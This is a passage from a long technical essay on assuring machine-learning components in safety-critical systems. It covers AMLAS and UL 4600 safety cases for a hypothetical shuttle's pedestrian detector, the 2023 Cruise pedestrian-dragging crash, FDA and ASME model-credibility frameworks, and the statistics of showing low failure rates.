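Completeness is much harder to achieve than this suggests. The ranges in MLR2 give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of every combination for each of the 43 classes of sign would take about 74,000 images, and Hawkins's dataset has about 52,000. Some combinations, such as strong glare in thick fog, may not be viable, but the team would have to say which ones and why. Merging the wildlife signs also fails to meet the balance requirement as written. These two problems may not matter much for stop signs, but the team would have to defend that claim too.

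The team divides its data into three sets. It trains and tunes models on the development data and evaluates candidate models on the internal test data. The model is tested on the verification data only after the developers consider it fit for release.

The fourth stage covers training. The stop-sign team starts from a network already trained to perceive the road for an autonomous truck, because it considers the driving scenes similar enough. It records this choice and later ones, with reasons, in the development log. Several of the resulting models meet the requirements on the internal test data. The team picks one that is Pareto optimal, meaning no other candidate does better on either missed signs or false ones without doing worse on the other. More than one candidate can be Pareto optimal, so the team also has to judge how much harm a missed sign and a false sign would each do.

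### Verification and deployment

In Hawkins's example, people who took no part in development create the verification data. They look for realistic situations in which the model might fail, so this dataset does not have to be balanced or complete. They add images at the extremes of the ranges in MLR2 and combinations of conditions that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

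Fog is a particular problem for the car's camera. The team adds artificial haze to its images in increasing amounts, and the detector's mean average precision stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. If that is thicker than any fog the car will meet in normal operation, the team can argue that the detector is robust enough to fog. Someone must therefore work out how a haze level of 0.5 compares with real fog on a real road. If the detector turns out to be too weak, Hawkins suggests that the team could renegotiate its requirements, so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog. (The verification pattern also has a branch for mathematical proofs about the network, but the methods do not yet scale to many industrial ones.)

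The network that passes these tests may differ slightly from the one that runs in the car. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the network's weights less precisely and may make the detector less accurate. The team reruns the verification tests on the car's computer to check that the detector still satisfies SR1 to SR3.

The deployment stage also includes plans for monitoring. Online monitoring compares the component's performance with its safety requirements during operation, so that the vehicle can switch to another component or mode if necessary. Offline monitoring checks for changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. At one prostate cancer service, it led to a review of the hazard analysis.

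### What AMLAS leaves to others

A finished AMLAS safety case contains no level or score, so reviewers have to read the argument and decide whether they believe the top claim. A manager also cannot compare the stop-sign detector with an aerodynamics surrogate at a glance, which NASA's scale would allow.

AMLAS has no pass mark either. The 95% in SR1 and the 0.90 in MLR1 are specific to the example, and another team would have to derive its own. Hawkins and colleagues treat acceptable risk targets as an input to the method. A team might take them from the performance of an existing system, from standards or from people who know the setting well. Paterson and colleagues say that how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements and how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds are still open questions.

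An AMLAS argument depends most on assumption A1.1 in the first pattern, that the system safety process has correctly identified the requirements on the component. Hawkins and colleagues leave the evidence for this to the safety case for the whole system. For the shuttle, the second stage should expose the problem with the box rule, because the team would have to show that the rule satisfies a requirement to identify pedestrians. But if nobody has listed falls among standing passengers as a hazard, every branch of the detector's argument could be sound and the shuttle could still injure passengers by braking for objects that aren't there.

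York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy oversells the method on its web page, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by promising assurance that a system "will perform safely and as expected". Paterson and colleagues are more careful, writing that teams must combine AMLAS with guidance on the safety of the wider system, and that it mainly suits supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before release. They focus mainly on traditional components such as image classifiers, not large language models.

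### Later work and ISO/PAS 8800

The group has since worked on how people write safety cases and on applying the approach to a wider range of AI systems. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) addresses confirmation bias and safety cases that teams write after the fact or as a paperwork exercise. Its method, illustrated with an infusion pump, encourages developers and operators to think about when their system is unsafe as well as why it is safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) moves from learned components to AI systems in general, including those built on general-purpose models. BIG stands for Balanced, Integrated and Grounded, where "balanced" means that the argument covers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and equity. Hawkins's publication list also includes a 2026 conference paper on using evaluations judged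 by language models to argue the safety of AI agents.

Developers of the most capable AI models have also taken up safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. The institute's researchers have drafted templates such as a "cyber inability argument", which supports the claim that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. An AMLAS argument instead starts from what a component must do in a particular system.

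*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers in the car industry use ISO/PAS 8800 together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They first decide which parts of the vehicle function ISO 26262 still covers, and then assign AI-related safety requirements to an "AI system" that contains one or more AI components. ISO/PAS 8800 includes deriving the evidence to support an assurance argument for the overall system's safety.

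In Hawkins's BSI example, developers must trace each refined safety requirement to its source and justify it. They must give an argument that their chosen design and development measures work. They must also look for weaknesses in the data that could cause the system to breach a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and set pass/fail criteria for every test of an AI component. If the AI system meets its requirements for only some of its possible inputs, they must tell the developers of the surrounding system.

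Hawkins combines the outputs of these phases into a single argument, in five fragments that closely follow the AMLAS patterns. One requirement in the argument is ambiguous. Where no stop sign exists, the component must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means the same 1% limit on false detections as in SR2, but an engineer could read the requirement as allowing any false detection that the network reports with 98% confidence.

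## UL 4600 and learning from the field

An AMLAS argument depends on engineers having already found the hazards of the whole vehicle. UL 4600 is a standard for the safety case in which engineers must identify those hazards. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US standards organisation, published it in April 2020. The project began in the weeks after a self-driving Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

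An assessor who applies UL 4600 examines the safety case and does not test the vehicle. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the standard's lead technical contributor, told Mobility Engineering. "We're standardizing the safety case." A company may choose any sensors and software, but it must follow the standard's rules when it explains why the vehicle is safe. UL sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, so the shuttle's team would still have to derive and justify its own limits, as it would under AMLAS.

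UL has revised the standard twice, in March 2022 and March 2023. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), adds examples for self-driving trucks. The American National Standards Institute's web store lists it as the most recent edition.

### Prompt lists and assessors

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by a list of "prompt elements", which are topics the safety case should address. UL grades each topic as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Koopman describes the result as a comprehensive list of "Did you think of that?" items. They include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on fresh black tarmac. Companies can leave out topics that do not apply to their vehicle. A list like this might have reminded the shuttle's team to consider standing passengers.

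The scope of ULSE's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and its prompt lists as non-exhaustive. Because no list can name every hazard, design teams must add whatever else matters in their operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work. The scope also extends beyond the vehicle to infrastructure, services and support processes that affect its safety. For the shuttle, this could include the street lamps at the hospital crossing and the staff who clean the camera.

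UL 4600 covers the validation of any function based on machine learning but does not mandate a technology or design process. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman had proposed guarding learned components with conventional software, as Bloomfield and Rushby do. This works for planning and control because a simple program can reject a dangerous command. For learned perception, his diagram of how to validate each part of an autonomous vehicle shows three question marks. A safety case under UL 4600 therefore has to include an argument about the pedestrian detector itself, which a team could build using AMLAS.

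Experts from within the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case. An independent assessor then mainly audits whether it is complete and traceable, as Koopman explains in his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The assessor may be an employee of the company, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. The company does not have to publish the safety case. People who helped to build the vehicle therefore do the deepest technical review, and an assessor who checks only for completeness could approve a complete argument whose reasoning is wrong.

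### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 also addresses hazards that nobody listed by having teams keep checking the safety case after release. A safety performance indicator is a measurement, with a threshold, that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds in operation. *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy* (Fratrik and Nneji, 2020), a presentation to mine-safety specialists, lists three questions to answer with indicators: whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether data from the field look as the team expected. Unlike an ordinary performance statistic, an indicator is tied to a particular claim, so a bad result shows which part of the argument has failed.

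Here is how the shuttle's team might build one. All the numbers are invented.

1. **Claim.** Once the shuttle is within 20 metres of a crossing, the detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians there for more than five frames in a row. At ten frames a second and 15 km/h, the shuttle travels about two metres in five frames.
2. **Measurement.** The operator counts gaps of more than five frames. The detector cannot report people it has missed, so the shuttle also carries a laser scanner. Wherever the scanner records a person-sized object and the detector draws no box, a member of staff checks the video.
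3. **Threshold.** The shuttle passes about 500 pedestrians a day at crossings, or 10,000 in 20 days, so the operator should expect no more than one gap in that time. It sets the threshold at four. If the claim is only just true and gaps occur independently, chance alone would produce four or more in about 2% of 20-day periods. If gaps are five times as common as claimed, the count would reach four in about 73% of periods. A single gap that leaves the shuttle too little room to brake also counts as a breach.
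4. **Response.** After a breach, the operator immediately halves the shuttle's speed near crossings and puts an attendant on board. The team then looks for the cause. Suppose that all four gaps involve wheelchair users near the hospital's new entrance, and that the training data contain very few wheelchairs. The team collects more images, retrains the detector, repeats its verification tests and corrects the claim about data in the safety case.

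Another indicator could have given an earlier warning. The safety case assumes that wheelchair users are rare at this crossing, say fewer than 1% of pedestrians. Staff could check this weekly on a sample of video. If the share rises to 6% after the entrance moves, the assumption is false, and the operator can act before the detector misses anybody.

### Why fixing known surprises may not be enough

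Feedback from the field works best when the same problems keep coming back. In a 2018 talk, Koopman uses a simple calculation to show what happens when they don't. He supposes that a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and that its developers test it for a billion miles and fix every kind of surprise they find. He then compares two cases.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
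|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one given kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Average distance between surprises of any kind, before fixes | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Kinds that the developers meet in a billion miles | Almost certainly all, about ten times each | About 1,000, nearly all of them once |
| Average distance between surprises after fixes | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |

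In the second world, any given kind of surprise has only a 1% chance of occurring during the billion miles. The developers fix about 1,000 kinds, but the remaining 99,000 together still cause a surprise every 100 billion ÷ 99,000 miles, or roughly every 1.01 million. The fixes therefore make the car about 1% safer.

The developers meet about 1,000 surprises in either world, so they have to use the number of repeats, rather than the total, to tell which world they are in. If most surprises are of a kind they have seen before, few kinds are left to find, but if nearly every one is new, most of the risk remains. An operator should therefore record both the total number of incidents and how many are the first of their kind.

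Some real surprises are rarer than others. Developers meet the common ones first and make rapid progress, then slow down as they reach the rare ones. In a heavy-tailed distribution, there are so many rare kinds that together they account for much of the risk. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says a heavy tail of surprises "could make it impossible" to rely on a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. His slides have a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". He had not measured the tail, and the calculation shows only what would follow if it is heavy.

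Later experience has made Koopman more pessimistic. His 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* argues that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and learned that there are too many rare cases, usually called edge cases in the industry, to catch them all. Some are new combinations of ordinary things. A car should stop and then go at a stop sign on a fixed post, even if a pedestrian is leaning on it, but it may need to stay stopped when a construction worker holds a similar sign on a loose pole. Retraining may not help either. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried without success to help the robotaxi company Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He thinks developers are easily a decade away from catching enough rare cases for people to accept the remaining risk, if they can do it at all. Companies have a commercial reason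 to be more optimistic, but Tech Brew (2026) also reported in February that edge cases remained a barrier to wide use of driverless vehicles, and its interviewees included the chief executive of a company that makes them.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

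The pedestrian had crossed in front of the Cruise car against a "Do Not Walk" signal and paused in the next lane. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph and stopped within two seconds. Less than a tenth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

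Exponent found that the car moved a second time because its software wrongly inferred a side collision, for which the programmed response was to pull over. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop. The software inferred the location of the impact from its record of nearby objects just before the collision, when most of the pedestrian's body was hidden from the laser scanners and only a raised leg was in view. A map error also contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane but the map mislabelled the lane's edge. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed.

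People disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman (2024) objects in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car more than doubled its speed while she was walking through its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. There is little dispute about the dragging. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

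According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car was designed to respond to a collision with a manoeuvre that would minimise safety risks and other disruption as far as possible. A safety case for that design needs a claim such as "after a collision, the car moves only if moving is safer than staying still". This claim failed on 2 October, as did a narrower supporting claim that the car can tell which side has been hit.

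An indicator attached to the broad claim would probably have given no warning. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reported that Cruise estimated a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur as often as every 10 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven only a little over five million miles in total, so the count of harmful movements after a collision could easily have been zero until the night of the crash.

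The narrower claim would have been easier to monitor. After every collision, however minor, staff could have compared the side of impact identified by the software with the side shown on video. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, later reviewed 2,759 incident reports from Cruise, including 34 crashes (*ODI Resume*, 2025). If the software had identified the wrong side in even one of those crashes, that would have been a reason to stop cars from moving on their own after a collision. Cruise could also have counted how often its cars lost track of a person standing within a few metres. This can happen without a collision, so the data would have accumulated much faster. Checks on where cars chose to pull over might have exposed the map error.

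Someone would have had to think of these indicators first. Cruise had used the faulty collision software since October 2021. After the crash, the company spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations to find out whether the problem could recur. It could have made the same search a year earlier. But Koopman notes that Cruise staff described the crash scenario as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", even though a pedestrian thrown into the next lane is foreseeable. A prompt list could have helped people consider a question they would not have raised themselves.

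The crash also shows why a team should agree in advance on how it will respond to a breach. Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and kept the fleet running. California suspended the company's permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused all its driverless cars two days later. It then recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote an update that Cruise said would have kept the car still. Cruise had already recalled its software once that year to fix a different problem, after one of its cars hit a city bus in March.

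### Limits of learning from operation

Evidence from the field arrives only after people have been exposed to the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept some "learning by doing" for new technologies when some failures can be tolerated, but not for systems whose failures would be irreversible or have very serious consequences for society. A slow shuttle with an attendant on board might qualify. Exposure also grows with the size of the fleet. If a surprise occurs once in 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a year will encounter it about once a century, while one that drives 100 million will encounter it about ten times a year.

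Near misses can provide evidence before anyone is hurt, but something other than the faulty component has to detect them, because a detector that misses a pedestrian also leaves no record of a near miss. In the Cruise crash, a side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, yet the software never identified or tracked her under the car. The car stopped because its wheel-speed sensors detected a slipping wheel. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, also found no sign that Cruise had alerted the emergency services; a bystander called them. The regulator's investigation also began partly with two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

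The shuttle's laser scanner is a partial solution. It works differently from a camera, so the two should often fail in different circumstances, though heavy rain may affect both. If another neural network interprets the scans, the team also has to justify trusting that network. Human review avoids this problem, but staff can review only a fraction of the video.

Koopman proposes that in rare cases the car should recognise that it is confused and ask a remote human for help. He admits that learned systems tend to be overconfident in these situations. The Cruise car asked for help after the impact but started to pull over without waiting for an answer. Its remote staff connected within about five seconds, when the dragging was already under way. A rule that the car must wait for them after any collision would have prevented the dragging without requiring the car to understand what had happened.

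Maturity scales are much less useful once a component is in service. None of the six elements in Sandia's original table covers operation after release. NASA's scale does better because it counts earlier use and measurements from the real operating environment, but the scores still describe the evidence on the day of the assessment. On Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, a host suggested grading vehicle components by technology readiness level, another maturity scale. Koopman replied that this left out the most important part, maintenance.

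When the hospital moves its entrance, the shuttle detector's scores will stay the same until someone reassesses it. But an operator who counts wheelchair users every week could find out within days that the safety case no longer describes the street accurately.

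## Fitting the evidence to the decision: the ASME and FDA frameworks

Sandia leaves each project to set its own required levels, and a team that uses AMLAS has to derive its own limits. Neither offers a general way to decide how much evidence a particular decision deserves. Medical-device engineers start from that question. They consider what could go wrong if a model misleads the people who rely on it, and ask for evidence in proportion. The approach comes from ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (2018), a standard that engineers usually call V&V 40. (ASME is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.)

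Device companies had begun to send regulators simulations as evidence, sometimes in place of bench tests or animal experiments. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, share Oberkampf and colleagues' doubts about more detailed models, and point out that complex models usually need more inputs, some of them uncertain. They want a model to be rigorous enough for its use, which also makes the most of the team's resources. The approach also lets a company that can't gather more evidence about its model rely on the model less.

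### How V&V 40 works

Engineers follow the parts of the standard in order, although ASME describes it as neither a step-by-step guide nor a quantitative method. They first state the question of interest, which is the decision or concern the model will help with. They then define the context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering that question, and list the other evidence they will have.

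In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) apply this process twice to one simulation. The simulation predicts how a titanium plate that surgeons fix across a broken rib behaves in a standard bending test.

| | Design change | New shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Does changing the number of holes weaken the plate? | Can the model predict how pre-bent plates perform? |
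| Other evidence | No tests on the changed plate | Bench tests on the pre-bent plates |
| Model influence | High | Medium |
| Decision consequence | Medium | Medium |
| Largest acceptable error | 5% | 10% |

The middle rows of the table give the model risk, the chance that a model's output leads to a wrong and harmful decision. Engineers judge it from two ratings. Model influence is how much the model contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome could be if the decision is wrong. The consequence is the same in both columns because a plate that bends or breaks could injure the patient or require another operation, whichever question the model is used to answer.

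The model risk then guides the choice of credibility goals. Park and Lee assessed 23 credibility factors, which cover verification, validation and applicability (how closely the validation tests resemble the context of use). Each factor has two to four grades of rigour, lettered from a upwards. For the number of test samples, for example, grade b means several samples but too few to be statistically relevant. Park and Lee chose the grades by professional judgment, aiming for at least b on factors with three grades and at least c on those with four. Three factors fell short. One was the range of test conditions, because they tested under only one condition.

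Finally, the engineers carry out the work and judge whether the model is credible enough for its context of use. The rib-plate simulation's five outputs differed from the bench results by 2% to 5%, within the 5% limit. The bench results came from four plates, after a fifth slipped during its test. Park and Lee chose a friction coefficient of 0.1 because they considered it the closest match to these results, then used the same results to validate the model. With a coefficient of 0.05 or 0.2, at least one output would have missed the 5% limit.

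Two of the five outputs failed a further check because their errors were larger than the estimated uncertainty could explain. Park and Lee accepted the model anyway, since the errors were below 5%. The model predicted that the design change would alter performance by less than 0.2%. That is much smaller than the model's error, so the prediction is convincing only if the error is nearly the same for both designs. Park and Lee acknowledge that physical tests on the changed plates would provide useful further evidence.

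The case is also a limited demonstration of fitting effort to risk, because Park and Lee did the more demanding work for both contexts and only the acceptable error differed. Another worked case, ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026), is about choosing which size of a knee-implant component to fatigue-test.

### FDA's seven steps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted these ideas to AI in January 2025. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and office tasks such as drafting a submission. FDA recommends seven steps, and notes that the main concepts in the first three draw on V&V 40:

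1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Two hypothetical drugs illustrate steps 1 to 3. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although the data showed that some were at low risk. The company now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so that those at low risk can go home. The question of interest is which participants can safely do so. The model's prediction is the only basis for this decision, so the model's influence is high. The consequence is also high, because a participant wrongly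 classed as low risk might have the reaction at home without proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high.

Drug B is injectable and comes in multidose vials. An AI system examines images of every vial to check whether it contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, for instance if a nurse cannot withdraw the full labelled amount, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before releasing the batch, so FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

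Companies should rate the consequence without regard to how they use the model, so that they don't count the same safeguard twice. In Drug B's case, sampling lowers the model's influence, but the consequence remains high.

Even so, rating the AI system's influence as low for Drug B is lenient. Sampling would probably catch a machine that underfills a whole batch, but it is a poor check on occasional bad vials. Suppose that 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled and the manufacturer measures 20. The chance that the sample includes any of the underfilled ones is about 2%, so the AI system is almost the only check on those vials.

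FDA does not take the two examples beyond step 3, because the right plan depends on the details of the project. It may request very little information about a low-risk model. For a high-risk model, it may request everything on a long list that includes the model's architecture, the origin and labelling of its training data, and its results on independent test data, perhaps from a different clinical trial. Companies should give confidence intervals for all performance estimates and, if a person works with the model, evaluate the two together. FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with its staff before doing the work.

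FDA lists five options for when the evidence is insufficient at step 7. For Drug A, the company could have a doctor confirm each low-risk prediction, which would lower the model's influence. It could also collect more data, give participants a wearable monitor as a safeguard, try a different kind of model, or give up the proposed use and keep all participants in hospital.

### Common ground with scales and safety cases

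The credibility factors in V&V 40 resemble the rows of a maturity scale, and their grades are cumulative, like Sandia's levels. But an engineer using V&V 40 has to choose each target grade to suit the decision. The same simulation could need grade c for one use and only grade a for another.

V&V 40 also resembles a safety case in that its question of interest and context of use fix what the model is for, much as a top goal and its context do in GSN. But neither ASME nor FDA asks for a chain of claims that connects the evidence to the decision. Drug A's company could submit excellent test results and leave reviewers to work out why those results justify sending a participant home.

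The shuttle's team could use the same two ratings. If only the pedestrian detector can trigger the brakes, its influence and the consequence are both high. If the laser scanner can also trigger them, the detector's influence falls, and the team needs less evidence about the detector but more about the scanner.

### How much evidence is enough

FDA acknowledges that rating model risk takes expertise and judgment from both the company and FDA staff. People can reasonably disagree about the ratings. For example, Park and Lee, following ASME's descriptions, treat a second operation as a medium consequence, but a patient might disagree.

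Agreeing on a rating does not settle how much evidence is needed. Suppose Drug A's company tests its model on records from earlier trials, and none of the 300 participants the model labels low-risk had the reaction. With 95% confidence, the true rate in that group is below about 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 3,000 such participants with no reactions, which may be more people than have ever taken the drug. FDA wants stricter acceptance criteria for high-risk models than for low-risk ones, but does not say whether a limit of 1% or 1 in 1,000 would be strict enough.

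The context of use may also be wrong. Viceconti and colleagues describe a model of how bone changes around a hip implant. Engineers validate the model on synthetic bone in a laboratory, but to apply it to patients, they must estimate each patient's bone density and number of steps per year. If these estimates are wrong, even a model that passed every check can lead to a wrong conclusion. Engineers can use V&V 40 to judge whether their tests are relevant to the stated context of use, but not whether that context is the right one.

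### Applying the approach to learned models

ASME wrote V&V 40 for physics-based models, and its framework for learned models is unfinished. Viceconti and colleagues explain that in most physics-based models, the error from simplifying the physics stays small and fairly constant over a wide range of inputs, then grows smoothly. A model that treats metal as perfectly elastic, for example, works well until the load is nearly enough to bend the metal permanently. Engineers therefore have a reason to trust predictions between the points they tested. They have no comparable reason with a learned model and can only keep testing it on more cases, so Viceconti and colleagues conclude that such models are "never truly validated".

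Viceconti later chaired a panel that tried to improve on this. *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of ML predictors* (Aldieri, Babarenda Gamage and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure that 35 experts in medical modelling supported. The developers first decide the largest error, ε, at which a prediction is still useful in its context of use. The model's error must be below ε at every point they test, not just on average. The true values used for comparison must come from measurements with an error no more than a tenth of ε. The developers then trace the model's errors to their sources and check that each kind behaves as expected. Random measurement error, for instance, should follow a normal distribution.

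Finally, Aldieri and colleagues consider what might go wrong in routine use. A learned model may lack an input that matters, because that input hardly varied in the training data. If almost nobody in Drug A's earlier trials took a certain antibiotic, the model could not learn that the antibiotic makes the reaction more likely. They suggest that regulators approve the model only for people similar to those in the test data, and widen the approval as developers test it on more varied groups. They also suggest that developers add a "safety layer", which compares each new patient with the people in the training and test data and warns the doctor, or withholds the prediction, if the patient is too different.

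The safety layer needs a lot of data. Even if a model used only five of twenty available measurements, its developers would have to record all twenty for everybody. The layer would still miss the antibiotic if nobody had recorded who took it.

Tracing errors to their sources is the least developed part of the proposal. Aldieri and colleagues "postulate" that engineers can devise methods for learned models similar to those for physics-based ones, but do not supply any. They also want assurance that the error never exceeds ε within the model's limits of validity. No finite set of tests can establish that, and they accept the remaining risk.

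Aldieri and colleagues see their procedure as complementary to FDA's. A company uses a risk rating to decide how demanding to be, and ε turns this into a number that depends on the use. Park and Lee instead took their 5% limit from the standard's grade for that level of risk, not from how much error a patient could tolerate. The procedure would need some adaptation for Drug A, because Aldieri and colleagues focus on models that predict a quantity, and Drug A's model sorts people into two groups.

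### Where the FDA guidance stands

The drug guidance was still a draft in July 2026, more than a year after the comment period closed, according to Henderson's *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Henderson advises companies to start following it anyway. FDA's drug centre already has plenty of experience with AI, having received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

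Staff changes may slow the work. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have both left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as its contact at the drug centre, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now leads AI efforts across the agency. However, Eglovitch (2026) reported in July, in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, that the drug centre plans further guidance on assuring AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations.

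Since November, the FDA has used "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", in line with an executive order (FDA, 2026). Anyone searching for these documents will find both terms on its website during the transition.

In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly issued ten principles for using AI in drug development. They include a clear context of use, a risk-based approach and management throughout the life cycle (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). The principles are non-binding and too general to determine how much evidence a model needs.

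In August, FDA's device centre took up the same question for devices that use generative AI in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is a discussion paper, not draft guidance. Comments closed on 19 October. FDA proposes to judge risk by what the software does, which can range from giving information to acting by itself, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes the similarity to the drug draft's risk matrix and criticises FDA for not describing the scrutiny it would expect in each region of the new matrix.

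An important difference between the two matrices is that model influence depends on what other evidence people have, whereas the new scale depends on how far the software directs action or takes it. Software that only gives information would rate low on the new scale, even if a doctor had no other evidence.

Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) reports that FDA is also considering a competency-based approach, inspired by how hospitals evaluate and credential clinicians. FDA is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That would bring device regulation closer to UL 4600, but it would also bring the drawbacks of learning from operation.

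## Whether a good process shows a good model

Some of the evidence used in a maturity score or a safety case describes how people built the model, such as a record of who labelled the images. The rest describes how the finished model performs, such as how many pedestrians it misses in new images. Engineers disagree about how far a careful development process justifies trust in the model.

Oberkampf and colleagues write that software engineers learned "many times the hard way" that large projects depend on planning and managing everything that contributes to quality. But they say their own scale grades an "effort, or process" and "does not assess whether" the predictions are accurate enough for the application.

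In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) call for evidence about the finished model. They argue that careful construction removes faults but doesn't show how often the remaining ones will cause failures. A team therefore needs careful construction to reach a target failure rate, but can't use it to prove that the model has reached that rate. In their example, a detector must miss a stop sign without warning in fewer than 2 cases out of 1,000. To show this with 99.99% confidence, the team tests the detector on 100,000 images of stop signs and must find fewer than 149 misses.

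A target of 2 in 1,000 is easy to test. The best argument for process evidence concerns targets that are far lower.

### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Suppose a component fails with probability p in each hour, independently of every other hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n hours without a failure, the tester can reject any value of p for which this chance is below 5%, with 95% confidence. The highest value that the tester cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

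To show a rate below one failure in a million hours, a team needs about three million hours without a failure. One vehicle running day and night would take 342 years. If it fails once, the team needs about 4.7 million hours.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to American roads, where 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to do this. If the cars did kill people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time.

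| Claim to show with 95% confidence | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|
| The shuttle's detector loses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians for more than five frames | 30,000 pedestrians |
| Fewer reported injuries than with human drivers (77 per 100 million miles) | 3.9 million miles |
| Fewer deaths than with human drivers (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles |
| Less than one death per billion miles | 3 billion miles |

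Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they must have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million soon afterwards. This does not complete the demonstration that Kalra and Paddock described, which also requires that nobody died. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injuries, and says it has too few miles to reach a statistically significant result for deaths alone. For the combined category, it reports about 3 crashes, 95% fewer than the 58 it would have expected from human drivers on the same streets.

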